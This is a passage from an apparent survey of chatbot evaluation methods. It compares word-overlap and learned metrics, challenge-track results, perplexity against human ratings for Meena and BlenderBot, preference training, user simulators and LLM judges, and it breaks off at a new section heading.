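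They took 20 codes from each data set and five sentences for each code, and had people rate how well each sentence fitted. They kept the ratings from 11 of the 18 raters. METEOR's Spearman correlations with the ratings were 0.30 and 0.35 on the two sets, compared with 0.19 on Liu and colleagues' Twitter data. ROUGE-L's were 0.29 and 0.35, compared with 0.12.

BLEU didn't improve in the same way. On the set with one reference per code, its Spearman correlation was −0.32, although its Pearson correlation was between 0.46 and 0.58. On the set with two references, the Spearman correlation was about 0.1. Sharma and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to having only one reference. The spread of ratings probably matters too. Most sentences got the top rating, so the ranks depend on small differences between good sentences, while a few bad sentences can produce a high Pearson correlation.

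There are two more reasons for caution. One sentence in five was the reference itself, which matches itself perfectly, so any word-overlap metric looks better as long as people like the reference. The raters also agreed with each other less than Liu and colleagues' volunteers did. The correlation between two halves of the raters was 0.81 on one data set and 0.65 on the other. Sharma and colleagues recommend METEOR over BLEU for this kind of task, but conclude that human evaluation is much more reliable than any of the metrics.

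### ADEM: learning from human ratings

Lowe and colleagues trained a model to predict the ratings directly. They collected 4,104 replies to Twitter messages, from the same three chatbots and from people, and had crowdworkers rate each one from 1 to 5. Word overlap matched the ratings no better on this larger set. BLEU with word pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.04 with the ratings, METEOR 0.02 and ROUGE-L 0.06.

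Their metric, ADEM, begins with a neural network that turns any text into a vector. The network learns to do this by predicting the next message in Twitter conversations, without seeing any ratings. ADEM uses it to compute a vector **c** for the context, **r** for the reference reply and **b** for the chatbot's reply, and combines them as follows:

score = (**c** · M**b** + **r** · N**b** − α) / β

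M and N are tables of numbers that transform the reply's vector so that ADEM can compare it with the context and the reference. The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the products. The constants α and β rescale the result to roughly 1 to 5. Training adjusts M and N to minimize the squared difference between the score and the human rating. Before this step, the correlation between the scores and the ratings was about zero, so any later correlation comes from training on the ratings.

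On 616 replies to contexts it hadn't seen, ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human ratings. Each reply had only one rating, and noise in those ratings lowers the correlation. If we treat the crowdworkers' median agreement (a kappa of 0.63) as the reliability of one rating, even a perfect metric would have reached about 0.79.

Lowe and colleagues also trained a version that compared the reply only with the context, and another that compared it only with the reference. Their scores had correlations of 0.37 and 0.35 with human ratings. The reference reply, which takes a recorded human conversation to obtain, was no more useful than the context, which every chatbot already has. Most later metrics dropped the reference.

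At system level, ADEM's Pearson correlation was 0.954, while BLEU's was between −0.54 and 0.31, depending on the length of the word runs it compared. These figures come from only four sources of replies, one of them human. In practice a developer would use ADEM on a new chatbot, so the researchers also left each of the four sources out of training in turn and tested ADEM on its replies. The average Spearman correlation was 0.15, and for one of the retrieval chatbots it was 0.03. Part of this drop is expected, since replies from one source vary less in quality than replies from four. But a developer who wants to know which of a new chatbot's replies are good also has replies from only one source.

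ADEM also avoided extreme scores. In one Twitter conversation, somebody says they have just beaten a video game, and the other person offers them a cookie and tells them to come and get it. The crowdworker scored the reply "no way man." 5 and "i'm going to go to the mall." 1, while ADEM scored them 3.4 and 2.9. Squared error penalizes large errors heavily, so a model trained on it learns to predict scores near the middle when the right score is uncertain.

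Lowe and colleagues also worried about generic replies. People often rate them highly because they suit many contexts, and a model that learns to predict those ratings will rate them highly too.

### RUBER, USR and FED: doing without ratings

Human ratings are expensive, and a metric trained on them may only work for the topics and chatbots it learned from. *RUBER* (2017) introduced a metric that needs no ratings and combines two scores. The first compares the word vectors of the reply with those of the reference. The second comes from a neural network that scores a reply given its context. The network is trained to score the real reply from a recorded conversation higher, by some margin, than a random reply from another conversation.

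*USR* (2020) dropped the reference reply and used a separate model for each quality. Yeh and colleagues describe three of these models. The first, a language model, measures fluency by hiding words in the reply and estimating how predictable they are. The second, trained to tell real replies from random ones, measures relevance. In some datasets each speaker gets a few facts to talk about, and the third model measures whether the reply uses them. USR combines the three scores into one, but a developer can also look at each separately to find out what is wrong with a reply.

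Yeh and colleagues tested USR on two datasets that its developers had collected. Its reply-level Pearson correlations with human ratings were 0.41 and 0.44, compared with 0.25 and 0.13 for RUBER. On the second dataset, USR ranked the chatbots exactly as people did, for a system-level Spearman correlation of 1.0. But that dataset had only four chatbots, and six of the study's 23 metrics got 1.0, including QuestEval, which wasn't designed for conversation.

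*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) introduced a metric called FED, which uses DialoGPT to compute how likely the user's next message is to be, for example, a complaint that the chatbot is boring. If the complaint is likely, the chatbot was probably boring. FED measures 18 qualities this way, using different follow-up messages, and needs no training on ratings and no reference reply.

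FED and perplexity both use the probability that a language model gives to a text, but in FED a separate model predicts how a user would react to what the chatbot said. FED scores therefore depend on the chatbot's decoding method, and FED works on retrieval chatbots too. It can in principle penalise a dull reply, but it can miss boredom when a user changes the subject or leaves without complaining.

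The paper that introduced FED reports moderate to strong correlation with human judgement. Yeh and colleagues averaged FED's separate scores and compared the average with ratings of overall quality. On FED's own dataset, the Pearson correlation was 0.12 for replies and 0.22 for whole conversations. They caution that averaging is crude, since FED's scores for particular qualities can agree better with ratings of those qualities.

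### Altering a reply to see whether the score notices

Correlations only cover the kinds of reply in the test. Researchers can also change a reply in a way that should change its rating and check whether the score moves. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tried a range of such changes on ADEM and found that reversing the word order was enough to make it score replies wrongly.

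They trace such failures partly to the formula. For a given context and reference, M, N, **c** and **r** are fixed, so they reduce to a single vector **w**, and the score is (**w** · **b** − α) / β. A reply's score therefore depends only on how far its vector **b** extends in the direction of **w**. The formula doesn't guarantee the highest score to a reply that matches the reference, and a nonsensical reply can score well if its vector extends far enough. Tests on ordinary replies would rarely reveal this, because few chatbots produce sentences with the words in reverse order.

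RUBER and the relevance part of USR have a different weakness because of how they are trained. A random reply from another conversation is usually off topic, so a model can learn to reject it just by checking the topic. Chatbots more often go wrong while staying on topic. In 2020 Sai and other researchers therefore built a training set that included irrelevant replies designed to mislead a scorer, along with several relevant replies that people wrote for each context, and used it to train a metric called DEB. In Yeh and colleagues' comparison, DEB did best of all the metrics on two datasets collected without involving DEB or its developers, but its correlations there were only 0.34 and 0.36.

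### Twenty-three metrics on ten datasets

The developers of these metrics had mostly tested them on different data, so nobody could tell which was best. Yeh and colleagues ran 23 of them on ten sets of rated replies or conversations. The table shows a selection of the results. Each cell gives the reply-level Pearson correlation followed by the system-level one, and the column headings give the number of chatbots. The GRADE metric models how topics follow one another in a conversation.

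| Metric | TopicalChat (5) | PersonaChat (4) | ConvAI2 (4) | DailyDialog (2) | Twitter (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.34 / 0.94 | 0.25 / 0.91 | 0.15 / 0.78 | 0.10 / −1 | 0.31 / 0.63 |
| ADEM | −0.06 / 0.20 | −0.14 / 0.52 | −0.06 / −0.37 | 0.06 / 1 | 0.15 / 0.04 |
| RUBER | 0.25 / 0.88 | 0.13 / 1.00 | −0.03 / −0.46 | −0.08 / −1 | 0.11 / −0.07 |
| USR | 0.41 / 0.97 | 0.44 / 0.86 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.06 / −1 | 0.18 / 0.43 |
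| GRADE | 0.20 / 0.55 | 0.36 / 0.81 | 0.57 / 0.88 | 0.28 / −1 | 0.12 / 0.78 |
| DEB | 0.18 / 0.82 | 0.29 / 0.99 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1 | 0.21 / −0.26 |
| FED | −0.12 / 0.73 | −0.03 / 0.01 | −0.09 / −0.25 | 0.08 / 1 | −0.11 / 0.22 |

On DailyDialog, GRADE scored individual replies well but ranked the two chatbots in the wrong order. ADEM's scores for individual replies were close to random, but it ranked the chatbots correctly.

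The metrics' rankings differed from one dataset to the next. Seven different metrics had the highest Pearson correlation on at least one of the ten datasets (calculated for replies, or for whole conversations in the one dataset with ratings only at that level). Most did best on the data their developers had originally used. ADEM's correlation was 0.43 in its developers' test, but only 0.15 on another set of Twitter replies and about zero or less on every other dataset in the table. According to *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022), this pattern suggests that researchers often tune their metrics to the target data unintentionally.

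The mix of replies matters even when the conversations come from the same source. Three of the ten datasets use contexts from DailyDialog, but USR's correlation was 0.06 on one and 0.58 and 0.59 on the other two. The first contains replies from fairly capable chatbots. The other two contain replies from an older, weaker kind of network, and one of them also includes replies that people wrote, so good replies are easier to tell from bad ones.

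Weak chatbots also make word overlap look better than it is. On the Twitter data, which came from early neural chatbots, ROUGE-L had a reply-level correlation of 0.33 and beat every metric designed for conversation. The only metric ahead of it, BERTScore at 0.37, is a looser form of word overlap that matches words by their vectors. Yeh and colleagues explain that counting shared words can catch a reply full of irrelevant words, but can't separate replies that are all fluent and on topic. On the ConvAI2 replies, which came from better chatbots, BLEU's correlation was 0.003.

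*How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (2023) supports this on a much larger scale. It trained 1,750 chatbots and tested them on 1,000 short contexts with several reference replies each. The correlations in its analysis of metrics were lower among the best chatbots than among all of them. The scores are least useful for choosing between good versions, which is mostly what developers need them for.

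Metrics also tend to do worse on long contexts. GRADE's correlation was 0.57 on ConvAI2, where contexts average 23 words, but 0.13 on FED's dataset, where they average 87. The chatbots in FED's dataset were also better, so length may not be the only cause. But when Yeh and colleagues grouped replies by context length, many metrics got worse as the contexts got longer, particularly those built on BERT, a language model trained on fairly short passages.

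A metric can still show real agreement with ratings when chatbots are compared by their averages. One dataset has 2,200 conversations from 20 chatbots, enough for a meaningful ranking. On that dataset, FlowScore, a metric that follows how information develops over a conversation, had a Pearson correlation of only 0.15 with ratings of single conversations, but 0.91 with the chatbots' average ratings. FlowScore did poorly on other datasets.

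Since the metrics make different mistakes, Yeh and colleagues also took a simple average of all of them. The average had a correlation of 0.46 on TopicalChat and 0.52 on PersonaChat, higher than any single metric, and it tied with GRADE on ConvAI2. It did worse than ROUGE-L on Twitter, and its correlation on DailyDialog was only 0.16, but a developer with unfamiliar data would be better off with the average than with a metric picked at random.

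### The challenge tracks

The fairest test of a metric uses data its developers can't see in advance. The Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of contests that began in 2013, provides such tests. It held its twelfth edition in Avignon in August 2025. Three recent editions had a track for automatic evaluation, and each gave entrants some rated data for development and kept the final test data hidden. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings, averaged over several qualities or languages.

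| Year | Task | Best entrant | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Replies, five hidden datasets | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 2023 | Replies in three languages | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 2023 | Whole conversations in three languages | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2023 | Replies, reworded English | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 2023 | Whole conversations, reworded English | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 2025 | Whole conversations, ten qualities | 0.15 | 0.17 |

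The figures come from different data, so they don't show whether metrics improved between editions.

In 2021, the organisers released 14 public datasets for development but barred entrants from training directly on human ratings, because metrics trained that way tend not to work in new domains. Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues report in *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (2021) that all nine teams did worse on the hidden data. Team 7 fell the furthest, from an average correlation of 0.52 on the development data, about 13 points ahead of the runner-up, to 0.02 on the hidden data. The organisers don't describe its method, so the cause is unclear. The top three teams all combined several metrics, as Yeh and colleagues' average did.

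The baseline averaged two numbers: the similarity between the reply and the last message, and the probability that a language model gave to the reply. It beat three of the nine teams.

By 2023, the test data included conversations with ChatGPT. Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, describe a contest in English, Chinese and Spanish. The winning team combined several trained models with ratings from ChatGPT. Its result for whole conversations was 0.69, averaged over the three languages, but there were only three Spanish conversations, and the winner and the baseline both got 0.81 on those. Without Spanish, the winner's average is 0.62 and the baseline's 0.35. The organisers also found that agreement between the crowdworkers who rated the conversations was close to random until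 they brought in people who regularly did this kind of work.

In the other 2023 task, the organisers reworded the messages while keeping the meaning, so a good metric should agree with people as well as it did before the rewording. For single replies, the winning team's correlation was 0.49, about the same as for English in the first task. For whole conversations, it was 0.30, compared with 0.53 in the first task, and the simple baseline did best, with 0.48. The two tasks used partly different conversations, 59 for this one and 99 for the first, so rewording may not explain the whole difference.

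For the 2025 edition, the organisers allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, to discourage entrants from simply prompting the largest commercial models. The test data were 120 conversations between students and six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*). The organisers gave each student a topic, such as finding an apartment or asking for help because their homework was late. After about 15 turns, the student rated the conversation on ten qualities, including empathy, trust, relevance, repetition and curiosity.

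Only two teams entered, and neither beat the baseline, a single prompt asking the small model Llama 3 8B to rate all ten qualities at once. One team had picked the method that worked best for each quality on the development data, but these choices didn't carry over to the new conversations.

The official averages ignore the correlations' minus signs, so a metric gets credit for ranking conversations in reverse. The organisers mention that entrants may have used some scales the wrong way round. But if the scales were right, the negative correlations for how skilled the chatbot seemed, −0.10 for the baseline and −0.22 for Team 1, are errors. With the minus signs restored, the baseline's average falls from 0.17 to 0.12, Team 2's from 0.14 to 0.09 and Team 1's from 0.15 to 0.06, which puts Team 2 ahead of Team 1.

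The results were better for some qualities than others. For the overall rating, which students gave to their own conversations, the baseline had a correlation of 0.38 and both teams had 0.31. The small models predicted a participant's overall opinion about as well as the human onlookers in Svikhnushina and Pu's study, though that study used a different kind of conversation.

All the scores also rated the chatbot from the French company Mistral higher, relative to the others, than the students did, an error that more conversations would not fix. The organisers think this is probably why correlations were so much lower on the test data than on the development data, which had no conversations with this model.

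## Comparing whole chatbots: when lower perplexity goes with better ratings

A score that is wrong about most single replies can still help a developer choose between finished chatbots. Researchers usually test perplexity on whole chatbots, because it gives one number per model. Three projects between 2018 and 2020 published both perplexities and human ratings, and their results seem to clash. In the ConvAI2 competition, the chatbot with the best perplexity lost to another entrant. At Google, versions of Meena with lower perplexity got better ratings, and the relationship was nearly linear. At Facebook, one model either tied with Meena or beat it three to one, depending on a setting that has no effect on perplexity.

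### ConvAI2: first on every automatic score, second with people

The ConvAI2 organisers first ranked the 23 entrants by perplexity, F1 and the twenty-candidate test, in which the chatbot has to pick out the person's actual reply. Each entrant's place depended on its best rank on any one of the three. The top seven qualified to chat with crowdworkers, who graded how much they enjoyed the conversation from 1 to 4, but one dropped out. The table lists the other six in order of their grades.

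| Entrant | Place on automatic list | Perplexity | Right reply out of 20 | F1 | Grade from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | 6 | – | 17% | 17.8 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | 16.3 | 81% | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | 7 | – | 65% | – | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 5 | 29.9 | 14% | 16.9 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 3 | 29.0 | – | 16.0 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 2 | 31.4 | – | 18.4 | 1.60 |

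Hugging Face had the best result on all three automatic scores, but crowdworkers clearly preferred Lost in Conversation. ADAPT Centre ranked second on the automatic scores and last in the human ratings, well below the organisers' own retrieval chatbot, which people rated 2.44. They rated human partners 3.48.

Dinan and colleagues have no perplexity figure for the winner, Lost in Conversation, so its win doesn't show that perplexity failed. That chatbot generated its replies with a language model, so it had a perplexity, which could have been better or worse than Hugging Face's 16.3. Among the four entrants with both a perplexity and a grade, the two measures give nearly the same order. Only Happy Minions and Mohd Shadab Alam are swapped, and their perplexities differ by less than 1. An order at least this close would come up by chance one time in six, so it isn't much evidence in favour of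 perplexity either.

ADAPT Centre owed its second place to F1, a measure on which a constant string of nine common words scored highest. Its perplexity was fourth best, slightly worse than the 29.8 of the organisers' simple baseline network. The twenty-candidate test conflicts most clearly with human judgement, because Lost in Conversation did far worse than Hugging Face and Little Baby on that test, but people liked it more than both.

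The two annotators who regraded a sample of the chats helped explain why Hugging Face had lost. Both chatbots at times repeated themselves, contradicted themselves or were boring, but a common complaint about Hugging Face was that it asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, it began a reply with a question word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, compared with 12 times for people.

Perplexity can't detect a habit like this, because the model predicts each human reply from a context that people wrote and never has to continue a conversation in which it has already asked three questions. But the habit may not be the whole reason for the loss, and Dinan and colleagues call their conclusion tentative. In the experiment by See and colleagues, the most engaging chatbot asked a question in 66 per cent of its replies. Hugging Face's chats had four to six turns each, so its 107 question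 words opened at most about a quarter of its replies. Perhaps the trouble was questions that ignored what the person had just said, which the organisers also suspected would make a conversation feel disjointed.

### Meena: nearly a straight line

Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of Meena and measured each one's perplexity and SSA, which is the average of the percentage of replies people found sensible and the percentage they found specific. Versions with lower perplexity tended to have higher SSA. In chats where crowdworkers could talk about anything, the R² between the two was 0.93, meaning that a straight-line fit on perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA. This corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about −0.96. On the fixed set of 1,477 contexts, R² was 0.94.

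Noise in the ratings can't have mattered much. The team evaluated its best version seven times in each setting, with freshly sampled replies each time, and SSA typically varied by only 1 or 2 points. Sensibleness and specificity each improved as perplexity fell, so the link isn't due to only one of them. The result surprised the team because Liu and colleagues had found little agreement between automatic scores and human ratings.

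The versions differed in these respects:

- the number of layers in the network, and the number of attention heads (the units within a layer that relate tokens to one another)
- the number of training steps
- the design of the network, which was either a standard Transformer or a variant that an automated search had found
- whether the model learned from the actual next token or from another model's probabilities for it.

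The training data and decoding method stayed the same. The decoding method sampled twenty replies and sent the most probable one. The team also measured the SSA of other chatbots, including Mitsuku and Cleverbot, which both scored 56, but it had no perplexities for them, so the straight line includes only versions of Meena.

The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had an SSA of 72 in free chats. The team then improved it without retraining the model. Sampling from only the forty most likely tokens, at a temperature of 1, raised SSA to 74. Meena still repeated itself towards the end of about a third of the conversations. In one, it said it would love to go to Japan, and when the user asked whether it was lying, it answered that it would love to go to Japan too. The team added a rule that discards any candidate reply sharing a long sequence of words with an earlier turn, which raised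 SSA to 79. The finished chatbot also had a filter for offensive replies, but the team didn't measure its effect separately.

People score 86, so these changes closed half the gap between the best model and people without affecting the model's perplexity. On the fixed contexts, choosing among twenty sampled replies gave an SSA about 10 points higher than sending the first one. But choosing among 400 made the replies less sensible.

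Adiwardana and colleagues suggest that a human-level SSA may be within reach if developers can lower perplexity further, though they say it is unclear whether the trend continues below the perplexities they tested. The last 7 points of their SSA score came from decoding and filtering, so a developer in their position had good reason to try those before training a bigger model.

### BlenderBot: one perplexity, two results

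Roller and colleagues at Facebook tested decoding more directly with the chatbot later known as BlenderBot. They ran one model with 2.7 billion parameters using ordinary beam search, then with a rule that each reply must have at least 20 tokens. Its replies averaged 9.5 tokens without the rule and 21.3 with it. Meena's averaged 10.4 tokens, and people talking to each other averaged 18.

Raters compared both versions, which have the same perplexity, with Meena for engagingness. The chatbot tied with Meena without the rule and won 75 to 25 with it. In comparisons with human speakers, the rule raised the chatbot's share of raters' preferences from 21 to 49 per cent.

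The size of the gain may depend on the test. When Smith and colleagues had each person talk to only one version, longer replies lost almost all of their advantage. That weakens the case for the minimum length, but perplexity wouldn't have helped a developer decide whether to use it.

A second comparison varied the size of the model. On the four sets of purpose-built conversations that the team used for the last stage of training, the model with 9.4 billion parameters had an average perplexity of 8.59, and the smaller one had 8.98. The larger model should therefore have been slightly better, but it won 67 per cent of comparisons with Meena for engagingness, while the smaller model won 75 per cent. In direct comparisons between the two models, raters preferred the smaller one 56 per cent of the time.

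That 56 per cent is weak evidence that the larger model is worse. If the team collected about 140 comparisons, as in its tests of chatbots talking to themselves, a gap this large would come up by chance about one time in six. The two models also scored about the same on humanness against Meena, at 66 and 65 per cent. But the larger model cost much more to train, and in these tests it never did better than chance would explain. Roller and colleagues don't know why, and conclude that the relationship between perplexity and ratings is not straightforward.

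They also tried a design called retrieve and refine. A separate model picks a reply from a store of replies that people wrote, and the program adds it to the context. The chatbot then writes its own reply, borrowing from the retrieved one if that helps. On the smallest chatbot, with 90 million parameters, this raised average perplexity from 13.76 to 14.16, which is slightly worse. Without the minimum length, people significantly preferred the chatbot that used retrieved replies. With the minimum length on both, that chatbot won by only 56 to 44, which could be chance. People didn't prefer the chatbot with lower perplexity in either test, and how far it fell behind depended on decoding.

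### What a correlation within one recipe allows

The table compares the changes from the two projects. BlenderBot's ratings are the percentages of comparisons in which raters judged it more engaging than Meena.

| What the developers changed | Perplexity | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Meena's size, design and training time | fell to 10.2 | SSA rose to 72 |
| Meena's decoding, with the repetition rule | unchanged | SSA rose from 72 to 79 |
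| BlenderBot's minimum reply length | unchanged | rose from 50% to 75% |
| BlenderBot's training on purpose-built conversations | fell from 13.71 to 8.98 | rose from 53% to 75% |
| BlenderBot's size, from 2.7 to 9.4 billion parameters | fell from 8.98 to 8.59 | fell from 75% to 67% |
| Retrieved replies added to BlenderBot's context | rose from 8.98 to 9.78 | fell from 75% to 70% |

A chatbot's replies depend on how well its model predicts conversation, how the program picks words from those predictions, and whose conversations the model learned to imitate. Meena's versions shared their decoding method and training data, so they could differ mostly in the quality of their predictions, which perplexity measures. We would therefore expect the strong correlation between perplexity and ratings. This makes perplexity very useful to a developer who has settled on the data and decoding method and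 wants to know, before paying for ratings, whether a bigger network or longer training has helped.

This link doesn't show that lower perplexity causes better ratings. Longer training improves a model in many ways at once, including making it less likely to contradict itself within a reply. Versions of Meena with worse perplexity often contradicted themselves this way, and the version with the best perplexity did so far less. Perplexity reflects that general improvement. Setting a minimum reply length or adding a rule against repetition improves the replies without further learning, so perplexity doesn't change.

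The correlation also can't be used to judge a chatbot from another team. Meena's perplexity of 10.2 was measured on social media conversations that Google collected. The 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot has a perplexity of 13.3 on Reddit before its last stage of training, and 8.98 on purpose-built conversations after it. Each figure comes from different text, so they don't show which chatbot predicts conversation better, let alone which one people would rather talk to.

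Even within one recipe, a correlation over a wide range of versions does little to predict which of two good versions people will prefer. The larger BlenderBot's perplexity was 8.59, against 8.98 for the smaller one, which means it gave the average human token a probability only about 4.5 per cent higher. Ratings of 14-turn conversations may be too noisy to reveal such a difference, and other differences between the models could easily outweigh it. Dinan and colleagues made a similar point about ConvAI2. An untrained model does badly on every automatic score, and training it to improve any of them will also make people like it more, but telling fairly similar chatbots apart is harder.

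The same trend appears in newer work. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared three versions of one small model. As the average log-probability of real human replies rose from −3.56 to −1.72 and then −1.24, the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred the model's reply to the real one rose from 36.5 to 47.25 and then 49.75 per cent.

### Models trained on human preferences

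The developers of Meena and BlenderBot trained their models to predict what people write. Most chatbots now get further training to give replies people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. Contractors wrote good answers to users' requests, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Finally, the team trained the chatbot, InstructGPT, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt.

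In the first of these steps, ratings had already improved while perplexity got worse. The team measured the model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on example answers kept out of the training. The loss was lowest after one pass through the training data and then rose. The team still trained for sixteen passes, because further passes raised both the reward model's score and people's ratings. It used the reward model's score to choose the final version.

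Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, saw the same thing when they trained a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 example answers. As training went on, perplexity on held-out answers rose, but so did ChatGPT's grades for the model's own answers. They decided that perplexity was no guide to quality and chose a version of the model by hand, using fifty test prompts. The ratings from InstructGPT's contractors are better evidence because people, not a chatbot, did the grading.

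One likely reason is that extra training makes a model overconfident, which can raise its perplexity sharply. Suppose a model gives every token of a twenty-token human answer a probability of 0.2, so its perplexity is 5. After more training it gives nineteen of them 0.25 and the last, an unusual word, 0.0001. It now predicts nineteen of the twenty tokens better, but its perplexity has risen to 5.9. The low probability of the unusual word does no harm in a real conversation, because the chatbot writes its own answer and can use a common word instead.

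Preference training makes a model worse at predicting human text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo, two openly downloadable model families, with versions that had gone through preference training. The preference-trained versions had higher perplexity on all nine collections of text tested, which included encyclopedia articles, recent news and three sets of conversations with chat assistants. The researchers then trained every model further on the same kind of text as the test to see if the preference-trained versions would then predict it as well as the others, but they still did worse.

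Preference training also made these models worse at ranking possible next words, so exaggerated probabilities are not the only problem. The researchers counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one when predicting the last word of a story passage. The average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's first guess was right almost as often as before, 66 per cent of the time, down from 68, so the damage was mostly to its ranking of less obvious words.

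The same models predict their own writing very well. When a preference-trained model continued its own text, the most likely next token had an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the original models. Its answers were also very similar to each other. Among 100 answers to the same request, about a quarter on average shared an identical passage of about 25 words.

Li, Shi and colleagues didn't collect ratings, so the conclusion that people prefer models with worse perplexity after preference training combines their measurements with ratings from other studies, such as OpenAI's. The two sets of results are consistent because perplexity and human approval reflect different faults. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this using two distances between the model and people. Perplexity is high when people say things to which the model assigns low probability,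 while approval is low when the model says things that people would not.

Suppose people answer a certain question with A, B or C, each a third of the time, and never with D, which is nonsense. One model gives A, B and C a probability of 0.3 each and D 0.1. Another gives A 0.98, B and C 0.01 each, and D 0. If we treat each answer as a single token, the first model's perplexity is 3.3 and the second's is 21.7. But the first model gives the nonsense answer one time in ten, so raters who see one answer at a time will prefer the second, and they can't notice that it gives almost everybody the same answer. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) criticizes developers for currently evaluating the quality of answers while ignoring how narrow their range has become.

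### Where developers still use perplexity

Perplexity therefore suits models meant to behave like the full range of people. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used it to evaluate user simulators, models that play the person in a conversation so that developers can test a chatbot without recruiting anyone. A simulator that always gave the same answer would represent the public poorly.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained such a simulator to write the user's side of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The table shows the perplexity of three models on messages from real users. All three are based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and each got a short summary of what the user wanted.

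| Model | ChatGPT conversations | Conversations from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3, trained as an assistant | 21.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3, trained to act as a user | 4.3 | 7.4 |

The assistant version predicted users better than the original model, which seems to contradict the results for Llama 2 and OLMo. But the researchers gave the assistant versions detailed instructions for imitating a user, and picked the wording that gave the lowest perplexity. The original model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so it was probably less able to tell what kind of text came next. When the researchers trained both versions to act as users, the one that started from the original model had the lower perplexity, which fits the finding that assistant training does lasting damage.

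Besides perplexity, Naous and colleagues checked, for example, whether the simulator ended conversations when real users did and how varied its opening messages were. In 2,000 opening messages, the simulator scored 94.6 per cent for variety, close to real users' 94.0 per cent, while GPT-4o acting as a user scored 74.4 per cent. These tests cover the messages the simulator itself writes, which perplexity doesn't measure.

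Researchers disagree about whether to train simulators to assign high probability to what people really wrote. Gandhi and colleagues found that this method worked best. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, found that it did worse than rewarding a simulator when a language model mistook its message for the real user's. However, they dropped part of the earlier method's training objective to keep training stable, so their comparison wasn't a clean test of that method. They also left their version of it out of their experiment with 360 human judges, because a language model had already scored it lower.

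Loss on held-out text can also help predict which model will do best after further training. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), models that train longer on example answers do better at first, but their held-out loss rises and they gain less from the reinforcement learning that follows. The model that does best before reinforcement learning is usually not the best afterward. These experiments weren't about conversation, and the loss predicts how much a model can still improve, not how good its replies are now.

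To compare finished assistants, developers have turned to tests that grade their replies. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations between people and chatbots. The assistant under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and a language model grades it. WildBench results have an r² of 0.94 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbots. That is as high as the figure for Meena, but it covers chatbots with different training data, decoding methods and styles, because the test grades the replies directly. The result therefore also depends on which language model does the grading.

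## Language models as judges of conversation

An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to grade a conversation, label a reply or choose between two speakers. WildBench and many other recent chatbot tests rely on one. These tests are only as good as the judge's agreement with people, which researchers have mostly checked on small or unusual samples.

### How a judge grades a conversation

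The developer gives the judge a transcript, an answer format, and a rubric that describes the quality to grade and the criteria for each score. The judge then generates its verdict token by token, as a chatbot generates a reply.

Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, used a judge to grade nine agents, which are chatbots that can also query outside services such as a sports database. In each of 2,620 conversations, a simulated user made a vague request, answered the agent's questions and then made two follow-up requests. The judge marked every conversation for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability, in five separate calls. Consistency is the closest of these to coherence. Reworded to suit any chatbot, its rubric looks roughly like this:

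1. List the facts that the chatbot states about itself, the user or the topic.
2. Compare each fact with every later mention of it.
3. For each contradiction, copy out the earlier statement and the later one.
4. Ignore whether the facts are true and whether the replies help the user, because other rubrics cover that.
5. Give 1 for no contradictions, 0.75 for a trivial one, 0.5 for one that makes the chatbot less reliable, 0.25 for a serious one, and 0 for severe or repeated ones. If unsure between two marks, give the lower.

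A chatbot that told a user it was a lawyer and then a doctor would probably score 0.25. A person can check the verdict in seconds because the judge has to quote both statements.

Under the original rubric, an agent that never mentions the same fact twice gets full marks for consistency, so it can protect its score by saying little. Of the nine agents, GPT-5.4-mini queried outside services least often and had the highest average consistency score, 0.92. This may be a coincidence, but GenericBot benefited from a similar loophole when raters judged only whether its replies made sense.

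A judge can also sort replies into types without grading them. Moore and colleagues did this to test whether chatbots could repeat themselves on request or drop a finished topic. Their judge used written definitions to label each sentence of a reply as, for example, a repeat, a paraphrase, an answer or an acknowledgement. Fixed rules then determined whether the reply passed. After a user says "never mind", an acknowledgement, an apology or silence passes, and an answer fails.

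### What judges fix

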